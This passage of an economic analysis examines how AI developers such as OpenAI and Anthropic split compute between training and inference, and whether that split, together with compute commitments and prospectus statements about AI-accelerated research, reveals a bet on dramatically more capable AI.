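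Once more training no longer makes answers cheaper, additional requests raise only inference spending. In the earlier example of a fourfold increase in requests, training would stay at $1 billion while inference rose to $4 billion, leaving training with 20% of the total. A low training share could therefore mean that the company has already made inference as cheap as it can.

Rivals can also make a model obsolete before it has earned back the cost of training it. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only four months, which limits how long a developer can charge extra for being ahead.

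Suppose a company spends $12 billion training a model and expects to spend another $12 billion serving it for a year. If a rival's release ends the model's use after four months, serving has cost only $4 billion, and training is 75% of the model's lifetime cost. A company that expected the shorter life would have spent about $6.9 billion each on training and serving, keeping the split even. But it would need three models a year, so its total annual spending would be about $42 billion instead of $24 billion.

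Erdil acknowledges that his argument assumes developers know future demand. In practice, predicting demand is a large part of the problem. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spends 30–40% of his time on decisions about compute, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

### Amodei's explanation of the choice

Amodei also expects a split near the middle, but for a different reason. Erdil assumes a company that minimizes the cost of providing a fixed level of performance, while Amodei assumes a developer that wants both a better model and more revenue and has to divide a fixed amount of compute between them.

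He argues that the returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of compute brings the same improvement. In his toy company with a $100 billion compute budget, raising training's share from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by only 1.4, which gives about half the improvement of a doubling. Spending that $20 billion on inference instead would support $60 billion of revenue at the rate he assumes, if there is enough demand. He concludes that a developer will spend a substantial fraction on training, "like not 5%, not 95%".

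One way to write this is to have the developer maximize a × log T + b × log I for a fixed total of T + I. The answer is again T/I = a/b. For Erdil, that ratio is a technical exchange rate that engineers could measure. For Amodei, a also depends on how much a better model is worth to the company, including the customers it would otherwise lose and any extraordinary profits it hopes to make later. A company that expects more from better models would therefore choose a higher training share, even with the same technical tradeoff as everyone else.

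Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this objection. He said that if AI progress is fast and more compute speeds it up, a developer should spend more than half on research and give up the profit. Amodei answered that the diminishing returns he had in mind begin "after you're spending $50 billion a year".

Some developers may reinvest what they earn. The analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of compute costs about $10–15 million, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt used for inference. He suggested that a company could put all the difference into training. It would then spend 70–80% of its compute budget on training. That share would depend on its profit margin, not on any exchange rate between training and inference.

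*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives a more formal version of the developer's choice. The company decides how large a model to train, how much data to use and how many tokens to sell. Each customer will pay only for a model above some minimum quality, so a better model attracts more customers, but the gains diminish as quality rises. Under the paper's middle assumption about demand, the most profitable level of training spending grows at most 4.1-fold a year. Hao and Merrill compare this with fivefold growth in actual training compute and conclude that developers are increasing training too fast.

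That comparison mixes units, because the 4.1-fold limit is for dollars and the fivefold growth is in operations. Hao and Merrill put the improvement in operations per dollar at 1.37-fold a year, so spending grew only about 3.65-fold, which is within their limit. A company could therefore increase training as fast as developers have while expecting only ordinary, diminishing gains from better models. However, this result assumes a monopoly and enough training data. If data is the constraint, Hao and Merrill find that cheaper computing should reduce spending on training.

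### Comparing the prediction with actual splits

OpenAI is the best company to compare with the prediction because it has figures for several years. The table below assumes an even exchange rate and a lead of half a year to a year. The growth rate for 2026 comes from OpenAI's forecast through 2030, which leaves about $225 billion for inference. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending starts at the $14.1 billion planned for 2026, inference costs grow about 1.6-fold a year.

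| Year | Growth in inference costs to the next year | Predicted research share | Actual or planned research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.7-fold | 68–82% | 74% |
| 2025 | 1.7-fold (planned) | 56–63% | 48% |
| 2026 | 1.6-fold (forecast) | 56–62% | 69% (planned) |

The formula correctly predicts a large fall in training's share between 2024 and 2025 without assuming that OpenAI's goals changed. This is partly hindsight, because the 2024 prediction uses the growth that actually followed, and OpenAI may have expected less. The formula does not predict the planned rise in 2026, but if it is right, that plan would still cost only about 1.5–4% more than the cheapest one. A slightly different exchange rate between training and inference would remove the gap. If a tenfold rise in training saved 25 times as much inference, the predicted share with a one-year lead would be 69%.

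Anthropic's 60% in 2025 is also easy to explain, because it would be the cheapest split if the company expected serving costs to grow 1.5-fold a year with a one-year lead, or 2.25-fold with a half-year lead. MiniMax's 79% would require 3.7-fold growth even with a one-year lead. Z.ai's 95% would require about 20-fold growth, so the cost of serving is unlikely to be the main reason for its split.

All of these comparisons count the whole research budget as T, although Erdil's argument is about the training run for a particular model. If T covers only OpenAI's final runs, training's share in 2024 was 21%, far below the predicted 68–82%.

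The original formula leaves out the rest of OpenAI's research compute. If it were added with its own exponent, each activity's share would be proportional to its exponent. This other research cost 2.5 times as much as inference. To justify that much spending on cost grounds alone, a tenfold increase in this research would have to cut inference about 300-fold if there were no growth, or about 14-fold with OpenAI's actual growth and a half-year lead. Neither Erdil nor Villalobos and Atkinson measured how much inference such research saves, so the formula's success in predicting research shares may be a coincidence.

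## Does the split tell a capability bet from ordinary demand?

The split is weak evidence of motive, because a company making a capability bet and a company serving ordinary demand would often divide their compute similarly. A given split supports one motive over the other only to the extent that it is more likely under that motive.

### A likelihood test

Suppose a developer puts more than 60% of its compute into research. Suppose also that 50% of companies making a capability bet would do this, and 35% of companies building for commercial demand. These percentages are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. By Bayes' rule,

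new odds = old odds × (0.50 / 0.35) = old odds × 1.43

Someone who gave the capability bet a 50% probability before seeing the split would now give it 59%. Someone who started at 20% would move to 26%, and someone who started at 80% would move to 85%, so those two would still disagree almost as much as before.

A low research share is also weak evidence. On the same assumptions, 50% of companies making the bet and 65% of the others would have a share of 60% or less, so a share in that range would lower a 50% probability that a company is making the bet to 43%. OpenAI's share was above 60% in 2024, at 74%, and below it in 2025, at 48%. If we treat the two years as independent observations, together they would raise a 50% probability to 52%.

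The 35% may be too low for fast-growing companies. By the cost-minimizing formula, a company that pays for training a year ahead would go above 60% whenever it expected serving costs to grow more than 1.5-fold a year. Among such companies, a high research share could be equally common under both explanations, in which case it would not favor either one.

Measurement error weakens the test further. Suppose outsiders' estimates fall on the wrong side of 60% one time in five. Outsiders would then report a high share for 50% of the companies making the bet and 41% of the others, so a reported high share would raise the probability that a company is making the bet from 50% to only 55%.

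Raising the probability of a capability bet from 50% to 90% would take evidence nine times as probable under the bet as under ordinary demand. Six independent observations like the first one would almost be enough, but six developers' shares are not independent, because the developers compete for the same chips and customers. A more specific observation would be stronger evidence, such as a company planning a high research share for several years while expecting flat sales. If 30% of companies making the bet would do that and only 5% of other companies would, observing it would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

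The test also treats the two explanations as exclusive, but most developers probably have both motives. It may be more useful to ask how much capacity a company would have ordered if it had expected its next models to be only modestly better. Ordinary demand explains that amount, and the capability bet explains the rest. Both amounts would include capacity for research and for serving, so the split between training and inference doesn't measure either one.

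### Why a commercial company would train heavily

Models go out of date quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If Anthropic had stopped training, many customers would have stayed with an older model, but others would have gone to a rival.

Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter, compared with about 144% the quarter before. The slowdown may also be partly seasonal, because some people think customers use less AI in the summer.

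Training can also make an existing product cheaper for customers. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that lower price, customers have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. The new model is still worth training if customers run that many more tasks, or if they would otherwise have left.

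### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues examined whether OpenAI earned back the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish accounts for individual models, so they counted all its products from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11.

| Item | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | Monthly revenue grew steadily from $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
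| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion | Inference costs were proportional to revenue during the year |
| **Gross profit** | **$2 billion** | |
| Staff working on products | $1 billion | 40% of pay and stock awards went to running models |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending grew in line with revenue from its 2024 level |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion | They grew 1.6- to 2-fold from 2024 |
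| **Research and development before release** | **$5 billion** | Work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its o3 model in April |

OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending and Microsoft's share of revenue. Its gross profit covered only 40% of the $5 billion. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, and at the same rate it would have needed ten to cover the whole amount.

The research figure is the hardest to defend, because there is no clear way to assign research to one model. The $5 billion leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 depended on, including the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, but includes all of OpenAI's research from those four months, some of which was for later models. Sevilla and colleagues derived it from an estimate of $15 billion for the whole year. The audited figure is $19.18 billion, a third of which is $6.4 billion, and using that makes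 the shortfall larger.

GPT-5 paid for itself only if we count just research compute, leaving out researchers' pay, and assume the highest estimated gross margin. OpenAI spent about $7.9 billion on research compute in 2025, or $2.6 billion in four months. Sevilla and colleagues put the gross margin at 25–45%, and at 45% the gross profit would be $2.7 billion, just enough to cover four months of that spending.

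OpenAI must have expected more than GPT-5 itself would return to accept such a loss, but ordinary growth could have been enough without a capability bet. Its revenue was tripling each year. At the same margin, four months of gross profit a year later would be $6 billion, more than the $5 billion spent on research. If the research also helped with later models, OpenAI could earn the money back without building anything extraordinary. But research spending may triple too, in which case each new model would fall short in the same way.

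Sevilla and colleagues describe commercial ways to close the gap, such as advertising, which could bring OpenAI $2–15 billion a year without any new users. They also point out that Uber, a ride-hailing company, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI's losses would also make sense to someone who expected AI to do nearly all valuable work and earn trillions of dollars.

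### Why a company betting on capability would serve heavily

A developer that cares only about building extraordinary AI still has to pay for it. In a December 2025 interview, reprinted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Revenue also persuades investors to pay for more compute. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, above its planned range of $70–78. At that price, the roughly 801 million new shares Anthropic had planned to sell would raise $66.5 billion before fees, about nine times what the company spent on all its compute in 2025. Even an unprofitable model can help raise money, because it shows investors that the developer is making progress.

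A company that expects very capable AI will also want the capacity to run it. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on the possibility that AI will greatly speed up biology and perhaps cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. If drug companies paid for AI to do this work, it would count as serving, even though Anthropic had ordered the data centers because it expected a dramatic rise in capability. If Anthropic used the same capacity to run agents that improved its own models, that use would count as research. We would therefore expect some companies making the capability bet to have a low research share, particularly once they thought their models were ready.

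### Does Anthropic's plan depend on AI that builds AI?

A company's statements about its plans may be better evidence of its motive than its split between training and inference. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop" and that it expects to lose without it. That would strongly support the capability bet, but it is his summary of a 318-page document, and the passages others quote support a narrower claim.

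Anthropic's figures on its internal use of Claude show that AI-assisted research is important to the company. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April its monthly value passed what the company spent on staff, excluding stock. Anthropic also told investors that this use compounds the pace of its development.

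In November, Anthropic added a warning to the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules for increasingly capable models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the warning is based on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and Anthropic had not found that any existing model met the threshold. The company also admitted that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its research only after it had happened.

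Anthropic wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models autonomously without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives no date for full self-improvement and calls it "not inevitable". But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

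A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company believes, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. 凤凰网 also notes that skeptics see the warning as publicity. Still, misleading investors in a prospectus can be expensive, so these statements deserve more weight than a remark on a podcast. Anthropic clearly expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, and a company that only wanted to keep up with orders would be less likely to write this. The motive may still be partly commercial, since Anthropic may expect to lose to its rivals without AI-assisted research.

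### Commitments and contracted revenue

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 83 times the $10.8 billion of services its customers had contracted for but not yet received at the end of June, so the commitments look like a bet on something that does not exist yet.

The comparison is misleading, though. The commitments include deals signed after September and run for up to about 20 years, while the contracted revenue is as of the end of June and comes from customer agreements that may be much shorter. Much of Anthropic's revenue also comes without long-term commitments. According to Kahn, about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion, more than all its contracted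 revenue in June.

Comparing the commitments with current sales makes more sense. In the third quarter, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $67.8 billion and its annualized compute spending was $39.4 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The next table spreads the $895.4 billion evenly over different periods and assumes that this ratio stays the same.

| Period | Commitments per year | Revenue needed per year | Compared with the third-quarter rate |
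|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $45 billion | $77 billion | 1.1 times |
| 10 years | $90 billion | $154 billion | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | $179 billion | $308 billion | 4.5 times |

The commitments would barely exceed what Anthropic already spends if they were spread evenly over 20 years, but some payments are due much sooner. Forlini reports up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's compute through 2029, and $125.2 billion in rent over five years for Anthropic Direct, a program of data centers dedicated to the company. Together these would cost about $60 billion a year, 50% more than the annual rate at which Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. The true schedule is probably between the second and third rows.

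Even the third row does not require a new kind of AI. Anthropic's revenue had grown 12-fold in the previous year, and the company told investors that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Someone who expected a small part of that growth to continue could sign the same contracts. But $308 billion a year is more than Meta earns from advertising, and it would be easier to reach with AI that could do much more than today's models.

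The commitments are therefore evidence of both motives. They show that Anthropic is confident of much higher sales, but not what it expects to sell. It owes much of the money even if customers leave, and its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit covers only 16% of the total. Anthropic signed multi-year contracts partly because they lower the price of compute.

### Short-term compute and unmet demand

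Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending. It told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its longer contracts. A company usually pays this premium because it needs the chips before its own capacity arrives.

This points mostly to demand. Customers had been hitting usage limits in the spring, and when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May, it announced the capacity as an improvement for subscribers. If Anthropic classes its SpaceX rental as short-term, three months of rent at $1.25 billion a month would account for three-quarters of the $5.0 billion.

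But some of the expensive compute may have gone to research. Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 47%. Anthropic could have spent the extra money on a training run it did not want to delay, or on capacity for customers who never came.

Unmet demand is good evidence that a company could sell more of its existing product. It is weaker evidence of why the company ordered its data centers, because customers can run into limits either when the company has too few chips in total or when it has decided to keep many of them for research.

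### Arguments for and against reading motive from the split

If customers are waiting for capacity, every chip kept in research costs the company sales, so the split shows how much revenue it was willing to give up. In the first half of 2026, serving probably cost Anthropic between 15 and 40 cents per dollar of revenue. At those rates, moving $1 billion of compute from research to serving could have brought in $2.5–6.7 billion. A company that turned this down would have to value its research very highly. This is the strongest argument for using the split as evidence of motive, because it relies on a costly choice rather than on what executives say.

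One reply is that the lost sales may be much smaller than the calculation suggests. Many customers who ran into limits in April paid a fixed monthly price, so serving them more would have brought in no extra revenue at the time. The other reply is that research can be worth more than current sales for ordinary reasons. When most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a company that neglects its next model to serve more customers now could lose those customers by the end of the year.

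The best argument against using the split is that both motives lead to the same work. A developer needs research and revenue whether it is betting on capability or meeting ordinary demand, and unexpected sales can hide any small difference the motive makes to the split.

That is a good reason to ignore a single year's figure from a growing company, but some splits could still be informative. If a large developer's sales leveled off and it still put 90% of its compute into research for several years, ordinary demand would be a poor explanation. Z.ai has come closest, with 95% of its compute going to research, but it was a small company that did not yet have much to sell.

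### Developers, cloud owners and lenders

Even if the split clearly showed a developer's motive, it would not show the motives of everyone who pays for its data centers. Lenders, such as those at Lake Mariner, only need to be repaid. Suppose a lender charges 8% on a one-year loan of $100 and gets nothing back if the borrower fails. The lender needs repayment in about 93% of cases to break even. Because the lender receives at most $108, a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy would not justify the loan. A shareholder, however, can break even on average with a 20% chance of getting back five times the investment. Large loans are therefore poor evidence of a capability bet.

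Cloud owners are harder to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini also lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google would earn rent if Claude remained an ordinary product, and its shares in Anthropic would gain value if Claude became much more than that. If Anthropic failed, Google could use many of the chips for Gemini. A company in this position can build the same data center whatever it believes about future AI.

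### Which signs separate the explanations best?

The next table ranks four signs from strongest to weakest. The percentages are rough judgments of how much each sign might reasonably change someone's mind.

| Sign | Probability under a capability bet | Probability under commercial demand | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sales fall short, the developer still orders more compute for research | 60% | 15% | 80% |
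| Research spending is very large compared with current revenue | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| The developer plans to raise research's share | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Research's share is above 60% | 50% | 35% | 59% |

The level of the split is the weakest evidence of motive because growth and accounting both affect it so strongly. A change in the split is slightly better evidence, since a company's accounting methods often stay the same from year to year. But only a planned change deserves much weight, since unexpected demand can also move the split, as it did at OpenAI in 2025.

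The absolute amount of research spending is more useful than its share of the total because a rise in sales does not automatically reduce it. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and expected about $30 billion in revenue. Its existing customers could hardly justify that much spending, so the company must have expected either years of rapid growth or much more capable models. Expected growth could explain the spending on its own, which weakens it as evidence of a capability bet.

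A fall in demand would remove that possibility, at least for a while. A company building for customers would let its short-term contracts end, delay new orders and reduce research to fit its lower forecast, while a company making a capability bet would keep ordering for as long as it could raise the money. New orders are better evidence than a shift of idle chips from serving to research, as in Amodei's example, which reveals very little because the company has to pay for those chips anyway.

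Continued orders are stronger evidence for a capability bet than a research cut is against one, because a developer that cuts its research may still believe in the bet but have run out of money. On the table's figures, continued orders would raise a 50% probability of a bet to 80%, while a cut would lower it only to 32%.

Anthropic's third quarter doesn't show whether it was making a capability bet or meeting ordinary demand. Its growth slowed and it kept signing contracts, with its commitment to Google's cloud rising from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and November versions of its prospectus. But revenue still grew by almost half in three months, and a company with no interest in extraordinary AI would also have ordered more chips.
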